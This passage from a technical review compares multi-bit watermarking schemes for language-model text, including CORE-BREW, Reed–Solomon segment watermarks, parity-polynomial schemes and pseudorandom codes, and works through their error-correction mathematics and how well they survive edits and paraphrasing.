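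Steady insertions are harder for BREW than a balance of insertions and deletions, where the drift wanders around zero and more blocks stay within its search range. Even then, BREW applies one offset to the whole text, whereas Davey and MacKay's decoder tracks the drift from token to token as a hidden state. Kim and colleagues suggest moving the centre of the search along with the text, but have not implemented this.

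### Fixing the hit rate

Kim, Kim and Kim extended BREW in CORE-BREW, which appeared in June 2026. Since a constant tilt hits the wanted class more reliably at some steps than at others, BREW's detector can't tell how much to trust each token. CORE-BREW chooses a new tilt at every step instead. If the wanted class has total probability m before the tilt, the program adds

δ = ln(p\*/(1 − p\*)) − ln(m/(1 − m))

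to the logits of its tokens. The tilted probability of the class is then exactly p\*, whatever m was. With the default p\* = 0.9, the tilt is 2.20 for m = 0.5 and 3.58 for m = 0.2. For m = 0.97 it is −1.28, so the program makes the right class *less* likely in order to keep the hit rate constant.

The detector can now give each token a fixed weight, the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the token's observed class would be if the codeword bit were 1 and if it were 0. The weight is ln(p\*/(1 − p\*)) for a token in class 1 and the negative of that for a token in class 0. At p\* = 0.8 it is ln 4, or 1.39, so each token makes one value of its bit four times as likely as the other. At p\* = 0.9 it is ln 9, or 2.20. These weights describe the text before editing. Kim and colleagues leave estimating how edits change them to future work.

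If every token has the same weight, adding up the weights is the same as counting matches and mismatches. CORE-BREW's decoding is "soft" because some tokens get zero weight. The program caps the tilt, and it skips a step if the wanted class would still have at most half the probability, if one token is too probable, or if the entropy is too low. At a skipped step, the model samples without the tilt, and the detector treats the position as an erasure with zero weight. On 500-token texts, the erasures lowered perplexity from 18.6 to 15.3, compared with 8.5 for unmarked text.

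To locate the erasures, the detector must recompute the probabilities at every step, which requires the model or an equivalent one. The published algorithm also takes the prompt as input. A provider can run the model on a suspicious text but may not have the prompt. After an edit, the recomputed probabilities can also differ from the original ones, so that the detector erases the wrong places. Without the model, a detector can still read the classes and count every token equally, but Kim and colleagues did not focus their tests on that version.

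Low entropy can also determine the length of a block. *DERMARK* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) embeds one payload bit per segment and ends the segment only when the model's probabilities indicate that most of its tokens will probably show the right bit, so predictable passages get longer segments. On average, this took 2.26 fewer tokens per bit than the best earlier method. Because the boundaries aren't fixed, the detector uses dynamic programming to search for the division of the text that best satisfies both the rule for segment length and the requirement that each segment's tokens clearly favour one class.

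### List decoding and its false positives

CORE-BREW's default code encodes 7 payload bits as a 63-bit codeword and corrects up to 15 bit errors. A 500-token text holds seven blocks. Each block can have its own offset, from −10 to +10. The whole text uses a single split of the vocabulary, so a token keeps its class when it moves.

For every block and offset, the detector uses a form of list decoding that Chase introduced in 1972. It takes the two least reliable positions, erased ones first, tries all four combinations of bits there, and decodes each resulting string. The block matches if any of them decodes to the designated codeword. In the best case this corrects 17 wrong bits instead of 15. The block's total score must also reach 5.0, which is a weak condition. At a weight of 2.20 per token, three more matches than mismatches are enough, and about 40% of random 63-bit strings without erasures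 pass.

The detector therefore relies almost entirely on the designated codeword to prevent false positives. A random string passes the list-decoding test for a given codeword with a probability of about 4.4 in 100,000. Seven blocks at 21 offsets make 147 attempts, which gives a false-positive rate of about 0.65%. Kim and colleagues measured 0.67% after deletions and 0.83% after insertions. With 41 offsets the calculated rate is 1.3%, and they measured 1.0% and 1.3%. As with BREW, the calculation assumes that the detector has a particular payload to test.

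List decoding and erasure weights raised detection from 90.7% to 93.8% on unedited text, and from 66.2% to 70.2% after 10% substitution. The baseline was otherwise identical but used hard decoding, which fills erased positions with pseudorandom bits.

### Results after editing

Kim and colleagues tested BREW and CORE-BREW on 500-token texts from OPT-1.3B, with the same 63-bit code for both. They used two paraphrasing programs, DIPPER and one based on the language model T5. In this table, "payload bits" is the share of all embedded bits that the detector recovered correctly, with unread bits counted as wrong.

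| Edit | BREW, texts detected | CORE-BREW, texts detected | BREW, payload bits | CORE-BREW, payload bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% substitution | 65.5% | 70.2% | 48.9% | 54.9% |
| 10% deletion | 99.8% | 100% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 10% insertion | 45.7% | 52.5% | 26.9% | 32.9% |
| T5 paraphrase | 68.5% | 74.5% | 46.8% | 56.1% |
| DIPPER paraphrase | 48.5% | 56.7% | 30.5% | 39.7% |

False positives stayed below 1% throughout. The gap between deletions and insertions was even wider with Mistral-7B, a larger model, where CORE-BREW detected every text after deletions but only 36% after insertions.

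The mechanism doesn't explain such a gap, because an insertion moves later tokens one place right, a deletion moves them one place left, and the detector searches equally far in both directions. More likely, the two tests moved the text by very different amounts.

CORE-BREW's results without any shift search support this. The paper describes the deletion test as removing each token independently with 10% probability. After a deletion, the rest of the block is out of place, and about half of the remaining bits are wrong. Even with perfect embedding, the first block would stay within 15 wrong bits only if roughly its first 33 tokens had no deletions. That happens in 0.9³³, or 3%, of texts, and later blocks have drifted further. Yet Kim and colleagues detected 88% of the texts with no shifts at all, and 99% with a search of one place either way, so the deletions must have been much rarer than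 one token in ten.

The BREW paper describes its edits more explicitly. Its "deletions" replace words with synonyms that have fewer tokens, and its "insertions" replace them with synonyms that have more. Many common words are already single tokens and can't get shorter, while a rare synonym may consist of several. An editing program that aims to replace 10% of the words would therefore find few chances to shorten the text and many to lengthen it. BREW shows the same pattern as CORE-BREW. Without shifts and at δ = 6, it detected 90.5% of 200-token texts after the shortening replacements but only 35.5% after the lengthening ones. Neither paper reports how many tokens the edits added or removed, so "10% deletion" here is not comparable with a deletion channel that loses 10% of its symbols.

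The insertion results look more like the drift example. CORE-BREW's detection rate rose from 10.5% with no shifts to 52.5% with a search of ten places and 69.5% with a search of twenty. When Kim and colleagues required two matching blocks instead of one, detection at a range of ten fell to 5.7%, so most of the detected texts had only one matching block within that range. Even this test was probably milder than one evenly spaced insertion per ten tokens, which would misalign too many bits in every 63-token block at any offset.

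The substitution result is puzzling too. With a hit rate of 90% and a tenth of the tokens replaced at random, a block should have about nine wrong bits, well within the 15 that the code corrects, and detection needs only one good block in seven. But the detector missed 30% of the texts. Erasures may account for some of this, since the classes of erased tokens are close to random. Misalignment may account for more. Kim and colleagues searched for shifts only after insertions and deletions, because they assumed that their substitutions kept every token in its place. The same detector found 94% of unedited texts but 100% after deletions, which suggests that a small shift search also helps detect some texts that have not been shortened.

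CORE-BREW's effect on text quality is also uncertain. Machine translations had a BLEU score of 31.82 with CORE-BREW, 31.81 without a watermark and 21.7 with BREW. But a translation leaves the model few choices, so the erasure rule may have left most tokens unmarked. Kim and colleagues do not report whether the detector could find the watermark in the translations.

Paraphrasing did far more damage than the deletions. T5 paraphrases reduced the share of texts detected slightly less than substitutions did, and DIPPER paraphrases slightly less than insertions did. Kim and colleagues kept only paraphrases that stayed close in meaning and differed noticeably in wording, and they claim robustness only to moderate rewriting. The detector can still match a block if the paraphraser leaves one stretch of about 60 tokens mostly intact and close enough to its original position. But cutting a 20-token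 sentence from the opening moves everything after it beyond a search of ten places, even if nothing else changes.

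## Tying each bit to the preceding token: Reed–Solomon watermarks that need no positions

The green-list watermark can be detected without searching for shifted blocks, because each list depends only on the preceding token. A watermark that carries a user number can avoid the search too if the preceding token also determines which part of the number the next token encodes. An edit then spoils only the readings next to it.

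In an early scheme of this kind, by Yoo, Ahn and Kwak, a hash of the preceding token determines which bit of the payload the next token carries. Qu and colleagues, who presented their own scheme at USENIX Security 2025, found that this divides the tokens very unevenly among the bits. "The" alone makes up 3.4% of the tokens in C4, a large collection of web text, whereas an even split would give each bit of a 32-bit payload only 3.1%. Other words map to the same bit as "the", so that bit gets about twice its share, and some bits get hardly any tokens. In one example with 16 bits and 200 tokens, one bit gets 23 tokens and another gets three. A bit carried by only three tokens is often decoded wrongly, and one wrong bit is enough to attribute the text to the wrong customer.

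Qu and colleagues group the bits into segments, which evens out the shares, and protect the segments with a Reed–Solomon code.

### Reed–Solomon codes

Reed and Solomon published their codes in 1960. The encoder treats the message as the coefficients of a polynomial and sends the polynomial's values at several agreed points. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a finite set of numbers, such as the remainders modulo 7, in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work.

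Suppose the message consists of the numbers 3 and 2. The polynomial is 3 + 2x, and its values at 0, 1, 2 and 3, modulo 7, are 3, 5, 0 and 2. If the third value arrives as a 4, the receiver has the points (0, 3), (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 2). The line 3 + 2x passes through three of them, and no other line passes through more than two, so the receiver recovers the message.

In general, k message symbols give a polynomial of degree at most k − 1, and the codeword consists of n of its values. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than k − 1 points, so any two codewords differ in at least n − k + 1 positions. The code can correct up to ⌊(n − k)/2⌋ wrong symbols. No code with the same n, k and alphabet can guarantee that its codewords differ in more positions.

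A Reed–Solomon code needs a field with about as many elements as the codeword has symbols, so it doesn't work with single bits. Each symbol usually stands for several bits, and a wrong symbol counts as one error however many of its bits are wrong. That suits a watermark in which a misread segment tends to have several wrong bits.

### Segments in place of bits

Qu and colleagues split a 20-bit payload into four five-bit segments and encode them as six, over a field with 32 elements. The code can correct one wrong segment. A keyed table assigns every token in the vocabulary to one of the six segments. To build the table, the program shuffles the vocabulary and uses dynamic programming to assign tokens so that each segment has nearly the same total natural token frequency.

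Before the model writes each token, the program looks up the preceding token in the table to find the segment. It then hashes the key, the preceding token and the segment's current value to pick a green list containing half the vocabulary. In the paper's illustration, the text so far is "Matt sat on the". "The" maps to a segment with the value 2, and the resulting green list includes "floor" and "couch". The model prefers "chair", with a logit of 2.2, but adding δ = 2 to the green tokens' logits raises "couch" from 1.7 to 3.7, so the model writes "couch".

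The green list depends on the segment's value, so the detector can use the tokens to recover that value. For each token, it finds the segment, checks all 32 possible values, and adds a point to each value whose green list contains the token. The correct value gets a point from nearly every token, while each wrong value gets one from about half. The detector picks the value with the most points for each segment and passes the six results to the Reed–Solomon decoder.

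About 33 tokens carry each segment, and each of those tokens carries all five of the segment's bits. In the 16-bit example, grouping the bits in fours gives the segments 48, 56, 48 and 48 tokens. Larger segments would divide the tokens still more evenly, but each added bit doubles the number of values to try. Schemes that treat the whole payload as one segment must try more than a million values for 20 bits. They recover slightly more payloads than Qu and colleagues' scheme does, but by the paper's estimate one of them would take 8,300 seconds to read 32 bits, compared with 0.6 seconds for theirs.

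### What the edit bound assumes

The proof starts from pairs of neighbouring tokens, since each pair supplies one reading. An insertion, deletion or substitution removes at most two pairs from the text and adds at most two. After η edits, at most 2η of the original readings have gone and at most 2η new ones have joined them. If the code can correct t wrong segments, the theorem bounds the probability of recovering the wrong payload by

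1 − (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_t),

where pᵢ is the probability that exactly i segments come out wrong after 2η readings disappear and 2η new ones appear.

These probabilities depend on how many readings each segment has and how many of them are green. If 25 of a segment's 30 readings are green, a given wrong value has a 0.016% chance of reaching 25 points, and the chance that any of the 31 wrong values does so is about 0.5%. Fifteen edits can replace up to 30 readings in the whole text, or five per segment. The correct value's score then falls to about 23 points, and the risk that a wrong value equals or beats it rises to about 8%. If 29 of the 30 readings had been green, the correct value would still score 26 or 27 points after the same edits, and the risk would be below 0.1%.

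The bound therefore depends on a strong tilt. Qu and colleagues use δ = 6, which raises a green list's share from 50% to 99.8%. For each text, they compute the largest η at which the theorem keeps the error probability below 0.1%. The limit of about 17 edits for 20 bits in 200 tokens is an average over texts, so some texts have a lower limit. The average barely changed with larger models (16.9 for LLaMA-2-13B and 17.2 for LLaMA-2-70B) or other ways of sampling tokens. A provider can compute a text's limit when generating it, but someone who later runs the detector on an edited copy doesn't know how many edits to allow for.

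The theorem permits edits anywhere, but it isn't a worst-case guarantee, because the proof assumes that the removed readings are a random sample and that the new ones are spread over the segments at random. Qu and colleagues justify this randomness by assuming that the editor can't predict the hash, which excludes anyone with the key. An editor without the key doesn't know which tokens are green, but all readings after the same word belong to the same segment, so edits that cluster around particular words may not spread as evenly as the calculation requires.

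### Recovery before and after editing

Qu and colleagues generated 200-token continuations of encyclopedia passages with LLaMA-2-7B and counted how often they could recover the whole payload from the unedited text.

| Payload | Qu and colleagues | Scheme by Yoo, Ahn and Kwak |
|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 98.8% | 86.4% |
| 16 bits | 98.0% | 73.6% |
| 20 bits | 97.6% | 49.2% |
| 24 bits | 96.0% | 30.4% |
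| 32 bits | 94.0% | 8.4% |

Adding redundancy lowered the recovery rate for 20 bits from 97.6% to 95.6%. With eight segments instead of six, the code can correct two errors instead of one, but each segment has only 25 tokens instead of 33, so more segments are decoded incorrectly.

The strong tilt apparently did little harm to these texts. Twenty-five people rated 100 marked and 100 unmarked texts on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.84 for marked texts and 3.82 for unmarked ones. The same tilt may do more harm in tasks such as translation, where fewer words fit than in these open-ended continuations.

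Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) independently tested the scheme in *WeaveMark* with a weaker tilt, δ = 3, on LLaMA-3-8B. They recovered 16 bits from 83.5% of 200-token texts, while Qu and colleagues report 98.0% at δ = 6. The model and the texts also differed, but the tilt probably explains much of the gap. If the green tokens start with 10% of the probability, δ = 6 raises their share to 98% and δ = 3 raises it to 69%.

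Qu and colleagues report a recovery rate of 90% after a copy-paste attack, which mixes marked text with unmarked text, compared with 32% for the scheme by Yoo, Ahn and Kwak. After letters were replaced with look-alikes from other alphabets, the rate for Qu and colleagues' scheme was 86.4%, or 73.6% without the Reed–Solomon code. After paraphrasing, it was 80%, which was 18 percentage points higher than without the code.

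The paraphrasing result goes well beyond what the theorem guarantees, but it suggests that the paraphrases were fairly light. To recover 20 bits from 80% of texts, the decoder can misread each segment at most about one time in eight. By a rough calculation, that requires 55–60% of the pairs of neighbouring tokens to survive, if the changes are spread evenly.

Deciding whether a text is marked needs a separate test. Qu and colleagues add up the highest score in each segment and treat the sum as the number of green tokens. Unmarked text has no correct value, so the highest score in each segment is just the best of 32 random scores, which is well above average. For six segments of about 33 tokens each, the sum is about 135 out of 200, although any single value would score about 100. The ordinary green-list rule flags a 200-token text with more than 128 green tokens, so applying it to this sum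 would flag most human writing. The provider has to set a higher threshold, which well-marked texts still exceed. Park and colleagues avoid the problem by giving part of the watermark signal a fixed pattern that doesn't depend on the payload and using only that part to detect the mark.

Park and colleagues' own scheme, WeaveMark, also uses the preceding tokens to choose what each token carries, but each token carries a weaker signal for several bits of the codeword. At each step, the scheme splits the vocabulary in several independent ways, with different splits serving different bits, and tilts the model slightly for each split. Keyed coin flips decide the direction of each tilt, so the token probabilities, averaged over keys, stay the same. The decoder also weighs each bit by the margin of its vote, so a bit with 100 votes to 99 counts for almost nothing. A decoder that first settled each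 bit by majority would treat it the same as a bit with 100 votes to none. Park and colleagues protect the payload with short binary codes, including a Reed–Muller code, which belongs to another family based on polynomials. They recovered 32 bits from 89.8% of unedited 200-token texts. For 16 bits, recovery was 96.6% before editing and 86.0% after synonyms had replaced a tenth of the words.

### One parity per pair

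Janas and colleagues reduce each reading to a single bit. They write an n-bit user number s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ as the polynomial

f(x) = s₀ + s₁x + … + sₙ₋₁xⁿ⁻¹

and choose an odd prime q greater than 2ⁿ. A keyed hash turns the preceding token into a number α between 0 and q − 1. The program computes f(α) modulo q, and the next token carries the parity of the result, 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd. Any method of tilting the model towards one of two classes will do.

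In the paper's example, q is 17 and the user number is 0110, so the polynomial is x + x². If four preceding tokens hash to 2, 3, 5 and 7, the polynomial's values are 6, 12, 13 and 5, and the text carries the bits 0, 0, 1 and 1. Of the 16 possible user numbers, only 0110 gives these four parities. The detector can match each bit to its α by hashing the token before it, so the order of the readings doesn't matter. Order doesn't matter in the scheme by Qu and colleagues either, since its detector only adds up points.

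The full values f(α) would form a Reed–Solomon codeword, but their parities alone don't, so the standard decoders no longer apply and the detector has to search for the user number. Trying every possibility is practical up to about 20 bits. For up to 60 bits, Janas and colleagues propose a meet-in-the-middle search, which tabulates the contributions of the first half of the number and looks for matching second halves. They say this takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps. In their worked example, however, the detector goes through the whole table for every second half, which takes as many comparisons as trying every number. It can't just look up the matching parity, because the sum of the two contributions may exceed q and wrap around.

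A more basic difficulty is that both searches accept only a user number that agrees with every reading, so a single wrong bit would make them reject the right one. A detector for real text would have to find the number that agrees with the most readings. Exhaustive search can do that by counting, but the shortcut can't, because it discards a candidate at its first mismatch. Janas and colleagues also suggest dividing long user numbers into fragments of four or eight bits, which makes the search easy again. The hash would choose a fragment for each pair, much as it chooses a segment in the scheme of Qu and colleagues.

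They report no experiments on generated text, arguing that such tests depend on the chosen model, texts and attacks and soon go out of date. Instead, they propose to describe all damage by a single error rate p. Their only simulations are for an extension to diffusion models, which start from a masked or corrupted text and update some of its tokens at each step instead of writing from left to right. They leave tests against paraphrasing and translation to future work.

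### How many bits the readings can carry

The error rate p defines a binary symmetric channel. Each bit arrives wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the receiver can't see which bits are wrong. Its capacity is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

in bits of payload per bit sent. The capacity is 1 at p = 0 and falls to 0 at p = 50%, where the received bits have nothing to do with the sent ones.

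Janas and colleagues calculate the text length differently, assuming that recovery succeeds once at least n readings are correct. For a 32-bit user number and p = 30%, they find that 57 pairs give 32 correct readings with 99% probability. But the detector has no way to identify which 32 are correct. The capacity at this error rate is 0.119 bits per pair, so 57 pairs can reliably carry only about 7 bits, and 32 bits would take at least 270 pairs.

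| Error rate p | Pairs needed for 32 bits, by Janas and colleagues | Most bits that many pairs can carry | Fewest pairs that can carry 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 | 31 | 35 |
| 5% | 37 | 26 | 45 |
| 10% | 41 | 22 | 61 |
| 20% | 48 | 13 | 116 |
| 30% | 57 | 7 | 270 |

The paper's formula fits a channel that erases the damaged bits instead of flipping them. At p = 50%, it implies that a 32-bit number could be recovered from about 85 coin flips. The figures for fragmented numbers have the same flaw. At p = 20%, the paper gives 187 pairs for 64 bits, but the capacity limit for 187 pairs is 52 bits.

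The scheme may still work, but it needs more text than the paper suggests. At p = 20%, about the rate of red tokens in the test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the 199 pairs in a 200-token text can carry at most 55 bits. A 20-bit user number would fit easily, but 64 bits would not.

### What one edit does to the pairs

To find p after editing, we count the pairs that each edit affects. For example, the tokens A B C D form the pairs AB, BC and CD. Deleting B destroys AB and BC and creates AC. Inserting X between B and C destroys BC and creates BX and XC. Replacing B with X destroys AB and BC and creates AX and XC.

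| Isolated edit | Pairs destroyed | Pairs created | Wrong readings among the new pairs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Insertion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Substitution | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The program never matched the preceding and following tokens of a new pair to each other, so the bit read from the pair is right half the time by chance. The detector can't distinguish new pairs from original ones.

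When Janas and colleagues introduce the scheme, they describe the damage as smaller, saying that insertions add pairs "without affecting previous observations" and deletions "merely remove individual observations". In their later analysis, they count the pairs that each edit destroys and creates, but miscalculate deletions. They give a deletion a one-in-four chance of leaving no wrong reading because they assume two independent conditions must hold. But a deletion creates only one pair, and both conditions require that pair's second token to be in the right class, so the chance is one in two. One in four is correct for insertions and substitutions, which create two pairs.

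Suppose an editor deletes each token of a 200-token text with probability 10%. A pair survives if both its tokens do, which happens 81% of the time, so about 161 of the 199 pairs remain. The shortened text has about 180 tokens and therefore 179 pairs, of which 18 are new. If 20% of the original readings were already wrong because of embedding errors, the surviving pairs include about 32 wrong readings and the new pairs add nine. In total, 41 of the 179 readings are wrong, or 23%. The capacity per pair falls from 0.278 to 0.222 bits, and the limit for the whole text falls from 55 bits to 40.

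If each token carried its bit independently, a receiver who knew the position of every deletion could recover up to 50 bits from the same text. Working without positions loses about ten of those bits, because deleting a token also makes the next token's bit unreliable. That loss is reasonable for a 20-bit user number, since the detector needs neither anchors nor a search for shifts.

The same calculation for other random edits, again with 20% embedding errors, gives the following limits.

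| Edits to a 200-token text | Surviving pairs | New pairs | Wrong readings | Most bits the text can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 199 | 0 | 20% | 55 |
| 10% deletions | 161 | 18 | 23% | 40 |
| 10% insertions | 179 | 40 | 25% | 40 |
| 10% substitutions | 161 | 38 | 26% | 35 |
| 20% substitutions | 127 | 72 | 31% | 22 |
| 30% substitutions | 98 | 101 | 35% | 13 |

At a substitution rate of 20%, a 20-bit number fits only in theory, because practical codes of this length stay well below capacity. At 30%, it doesn't fit even in theory, and the provider would need a longer text or a stronger tilt.

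Clustered edits do less damage than these figures imply. Deleting a 12-token clause destroys 13 pairs and creates one, whereas 12 scattered deletions destroy 24 and create 12. Moving a passage breaks only the pairs at its two ends and the pair at the point where it is inserted.

### Repeated words and longer contexts

The calculation assumes that every pair supplies independent information. Janas and colleagues assume the same for any two different values of α, and they assume that two different user numbers give the same parity half the time. The second assumption has an exception. If two user numbers differ only in s₀, their polynomials differ by 1 everywhere, so their parities are opposite at almost every point. In the example with q = 17, 0110 gives the parities 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1110 gives 1, 1, 0, 0. This exception is harmless because it makes the two numbers easier to tell apart.

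Repeated words matter more, because every "the" hashes to the same α and so selects the same bit. A 200-token text contains about seven of them. At a 20% error rate, seven independent readings could carry up to 1.95 bits, but seven readings of the same bit carry only about 0.86. Janas and colleagues acknowledge that repeated words add no new observation. When readings are noisy, repeats still help a little, since the detector can take a majority vote. But the limits of 55 and 40 bits are too high for ordinary prose, where a few common words precede a large share of the tokens.

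Janas and colleagues see "precisely the same phenomenon" in the scheme by Qu and colleagues, where common words send too many tokens to one segment, but the consequences differ. In that scheme, each value of a segment has its own green list after "the". If "house", "river" and "answer" follow "the" at different places, each word provides a new test of all 32 values, because a wrong value's list contains each word with a separate 50% chance. Repeating the preceding word therefore loses no evidence, provided the segments stay balanced. Only a repeated pair, such as a second "of the", gives the same 32 results again. The proof by Qu and colleagues treats every token as a new coin flip for the wrong values, so its bound is too favourable for a text that repeats its phrases.

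Janas and colleagues suggest hashing the two preceding tokens instead of one. "In the" and "of the" then lead to different bits, and repetitions become much rarer. But each reading depends on three consecutive tokens, so a deletion destroys three readings and creates two. With 10% random deletions, 144 of the 198 original readings survive, the error rate rises to 26%, and the limit for the text falls to about 32 bits, compared with 40 for pairs. Janas and colleagues call the added sensitivity to edits "typically mild".

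The damage from deletions grows with each further token the hash takes. If it takes four preceding tokens, as in the SynthID watermark that Provatas and colleagues tested on DNA, only 116 of 196 readings survive the same deletions, and 30% of the readings are wrong. At that error rate the text can carry at most about 20 bits, so a 20-bit user number would need a perfect code. The best context length depends on how repetitive the text is and how heavily people will edit it, and the provider has to choose before knowing either.

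## Pseudorandom codes for random deletions and for large alphabets

A watermark that hashes the preceding tokens leaves a pattern that outsiders can find. If the hash takes the previous ℓ bits, a context repeats after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) outputs, along with its hidden preference for the next bit. With 20 bits of context, this happens after about 1,000 outputs, yet the watermark tolerates only error rates well below 1/20. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes this trade-off between hiding the pattern and tolerating errors, and proposes a new kind of code to avoid it.

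### Three properties

A pseudorandom code consists of three programs: one generates a key, one encodes and one decodes. The encoder draws fresh random numbers each time, so the same message gives a different codeword on every call. In a zero-bit code there is only one possible message, and the decoder merely accepts or rejects. The code must have three properties:

- Pseudorandomness: without the decoding key, no efficient program can distinguish codewords from random strings, even after collecting many of them.
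- Soundness: the decoder rejects any string that someone chose independently of the key, except with negligible probability.
- Robustness: the decoder recovers the message after the codeword has passed through a stated channel, again except with negligible probability.

"Efficient" and "negligible" are defined relative to a security parameter λ. The provider can raise λ for more protection, but this makes codewords longer. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. A probability is negligible if, as λ grows, it eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ², and every other fixed power of 1/λ.

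Pseudorandomness and robustness conflict. Encryption can make a message look random, but the usual methods fail if the ciphertext is damaged. Applying an ordinary error-correcting code to the ciphertext would protect it, but anyone could then detect the redundancy, so a pseudorandom code needs redundancy that only the key holder can detect.

### Turning a codeword into text

Suppose the model writes in bits and would print a 1 with probability p at the next step. In Christ and Gunn's watermark, the program looks up the next codeword bit and chooses as follows:

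- If p is at most 1/2, it prints a 1 with probability 2p when the codeword bit is 1, and always prints a 0 when the codeword bit is 0.
- If p is above 1/2, it always prints a 1 when the codeword bit is 1, and prints a 1 with probability 2p − 1 when the codeword bit is 0.

For p = 0.3, the printed bit is 1 with probability 60% if the codeword bit is 1, and is always 0 if the codeword bit is 0. Since a random codeword bit takes each value half the time, the overall probability of printing a 1 is still 30%. The printed bit matches the codeword bit 80% of the time. In general, the match rate is 1/2 plus the smaller of p and 1 − p, so it is 100% when p = 1/2 and 50% when p is 0 or 1.

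If truly random bits replaced the codeword, the output would follow the model's own distribution exactly. Anyone who could efficiently distinguish marked from unmarked text could therefore distinguish codewords from random strings, which pseudorandomness rules out. This holds for any feasible number of outputs because every response gets a fresh codeword. The scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues gives the same guarantee only for a single output, since it reuses one key sequence.

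The program must translate the tokens of a real vocabulary into bits. It can represent each token as a short binary string and influence every bit, but then the errors within a token depend on each other. Christ and Gunn suggest using a single bit per token to avoid this dependence.

Low entropy again causes embedding errors. Christ and Gunn measure a passage's empirical entropy, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that passage. They prove that if it exceeds c bits per binary token, then almost certainly at most a fraction 1/2 − c²/16 of the bits will be wrong. For c = 0.5, that is 48.4%. The bound is loose, since a model that always gave 0 and 1 equal probability would make no errors, but it is why they want codes that tolerate any error rate below one half.

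### Hidden parity checks

Their basic code hides many parity checks. Each check is a small secret set of positions whose bits must add up to an even number. For example, the codeword 00111101 satisfies the checks on positions {1, 4, 6}, {2, 3, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. A random string would satisfy each check half the time.

To encode, the program adds up a random selection from a fixed set of strings. Every string in the set satisfies the checks, so the sum does too. The program then flips a share of the bits at random, because without this noise anyone could recover the structure by linear algebra. The code's security rests on learning parity with noise, the standard conjecture that noisy sums from a random set of strings look random even to someone who knows the set. Christ and Gunn show that a set with hidden checks can also look random, though this requires either a stronger version of the conjecture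 or a second one. The provider can therefore publish the set and let anyone encode, while keeping the checks secret.

A string of zeros satisfies every parity check under any key, so it would always trigger a false alarm. The encoder therefore also flips the bits at a fixed set of randomly chosen positions, and the decoder flips them back.

The decoder counts how many checks hold. If each bit is wrong independently with probability p, a check on t positions holds with probability

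1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2.

At an error rate of 10%, a check on three positions holds 76% of the time, and a check on ten positions holds 55% of the time. Smaller checks withstand errors better, but an attacker can find them by trying every set of positions of that size on a collection of outputs. Christ and colleagues point to an image watermark with checks on three positions, whose key an attacker can recover in about n³ steps for codewords of length n. Christ and Gunn let t, the number of positions in each check, grow in proportion to log n. Checks of this size are just small enough for the decoder to work at any constant error rate below one half, even if an adversary places the errors, and large enough that the search takes more than polynomial time.

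Christ and Gunn send a short random seed using one block per bit, with a pseudorandom codeword for a 1 and a random string for a 0. The seed generates a long random-looking mask, which hides an ordinary error-correcting codeword that carries the payload. Sending the payload itself block by block would take a whole pseudorandom codeword for every bit. With the mask, the rate approaches that of the ordinary code for long payloads.

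Deletions make the parity checks unreliable. In the example, flipping the first bit would break only the check on positions 1, 4 and 6. If an editor deletes that bit and a 0 follows the codeword, the decoder reads 01111010. Two checks now fail, and the third holds by chance. As Huang and colleagues explain, an edit can break a check even when it occurs at none of the check's positions, because it shifts the bits that come after it.

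After a deletion in the middle of a long codeword, a check on ten positions still uses the correct bits only if all ten lie in the first half, which is true of about one check in 1,000. Shifting the whole text by one place restores only the checks that lie entirely in the second half. A detector could try every possible position for a single missing bit, which multiplies the work by n, the length of the codeword. But if 5% of the bits are missing, there are far too many possible deletion patterns to try.

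### Majorities that survive random deletions

Repeating each bit crudely protects against deletions. If 010 becomes 000111000 and a few bits disappear, the receiver can still divide the string into three equal parts and take the majority in each. But repetition creates long runs of equal bits, which don't look random.

Christ and Gunn replace the repeated bits with a random block that has the right majority. With blocks of five, the encoder turns a 1 into one of the 16 five-bit strings with at least three ones, such as 10110, and a 0 into one of the other 16. If the original bit is random, every five-bit string is equally likely, so the block is random too. They call this the majority code and apply it to the parity-check codeword. The receiver cuts the text into as many equal parts as there were blocks, takes the majority bit of each, and passes these bits to the parity-check decoder.

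Random deletions shorten all blocks by about the same share, so the cuts fall near the true boundaries, and they don't need to be exact. With n blocks of m bits, the typical error in a cut is on the order of √(nm) bits. These stray bits are random and largely cancel out, so they shift a block's balance of 0s and 1s by only about the square root of their number, (nm)^(1/4). The block's own majority has a typical margin of about √m, which is larger if m exceeds n. The proof requires m to grow somewhat faster, at least like n·log⁶ n.

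Many majorities will be wrong even when the cuts are perfect, but the parity-check code can correct any fixed share of wrong majorities below one half. The resulting theorem covers any constant deletion rate below 100%, combined with any constant rate of random flips below 50%, but it does not cover insertions.

This construction requires very long texts. Suppose an editor deletes 10% of the tokens at random and 20% of the bits are embedding errors, an optimistic error rate for a watermark that can't bias the model. By a normal approximation, about 31% of the majorities will be wrong. With checks on three positions, the decoder then needs about 4,900 checks to exceed chance by four standard deviations. The codeword needs about as many bits as there are checks, and each bit needs a block of similar length, so the text would need about 24 million tokens at one bit per token. The code would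 also be insecure, since an attacker could test all 20 billion or so sets of three positions. With checks on ten positions, the decoder would need about three billion checks.

The guarantee also requires the edits to affect each position independently. Suppose an editor instead cuts one passage, a tenth of the text, from the middle of a codeword with 1,000 blocks. The boundaries between the receiver's equal parts are then off by up to 50 blocks, and only about the first ten and last ten parts still overlap the blocks they should represent. Scattered deletions of the same total length would have left nearly every part in place.

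The embedding errors must also be independent of each other. Christ and Gunn say this roughly means that the entropy is spread throughout the passage and few tokens repeat. Golowich and Moitra object that decades of linguistic research contradict this assumption, because earlier words strongly influence later ones.

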